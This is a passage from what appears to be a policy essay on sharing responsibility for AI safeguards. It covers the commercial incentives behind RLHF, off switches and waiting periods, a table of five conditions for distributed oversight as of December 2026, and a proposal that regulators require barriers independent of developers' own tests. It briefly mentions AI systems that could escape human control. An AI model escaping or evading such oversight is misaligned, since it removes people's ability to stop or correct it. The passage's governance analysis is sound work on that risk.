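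The argument is strongest against safeguards that also make AI more useful. For example, Dung and Mai point out that training on human feedback makes models both safer and more helpful, so companies have commercial reasons to use it. The argument is weaker against narrow permissions, waiting periods and an off switch, because they limit what AI can do or how fast it advances. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that their argument might support restricting hardware or certain kinds of research.

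Anyone who proposes a safeguard should therefore consider how people will respond to it. If better training leads the software firm to drop human approval, the power grid may be no safer than before.

### When sharing would work

Distributed responsibility could manage the risk if five conditions held together. In December 2026 none of them fully does.

| Condition | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
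| Each duty has a named holder with the power to perform it | Partly met: the European Commission can demand access to models and order their withdrawal, but British and American testers need developers' consent |
| Safeguards fail for different reasons | Doubtful: many depend on developers' own tests and on the same few cloud companies |
| Minimum standards bind the least careful developer | Met in part of the world: EU law requires developers to reduce systemic risks, while California mainly requires disclosure |
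| Rivals can see one another's progress, including on internal models | Just beginning: Anthropic and OpenAI have admitted outside evaluators, on terms the companies largely set |
| Someone adds up the total risk and can stop everyone | Not met: Washington and Brussels can halt some models, but no authority covers both the United States and China |

The last condition matters most for systems that could escape human control, and it is the hardest to meet because it requires an agreement between two rival powers.

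Governments could improve the second condition much sooner and without a treaty. A regulator could ask every party what evidence its safeguard relies on, and mark each safeguard that relies on the developer's own test results. For critical uses such as power grids, it could then require at least one barrier that would still hold if those results were wrong.
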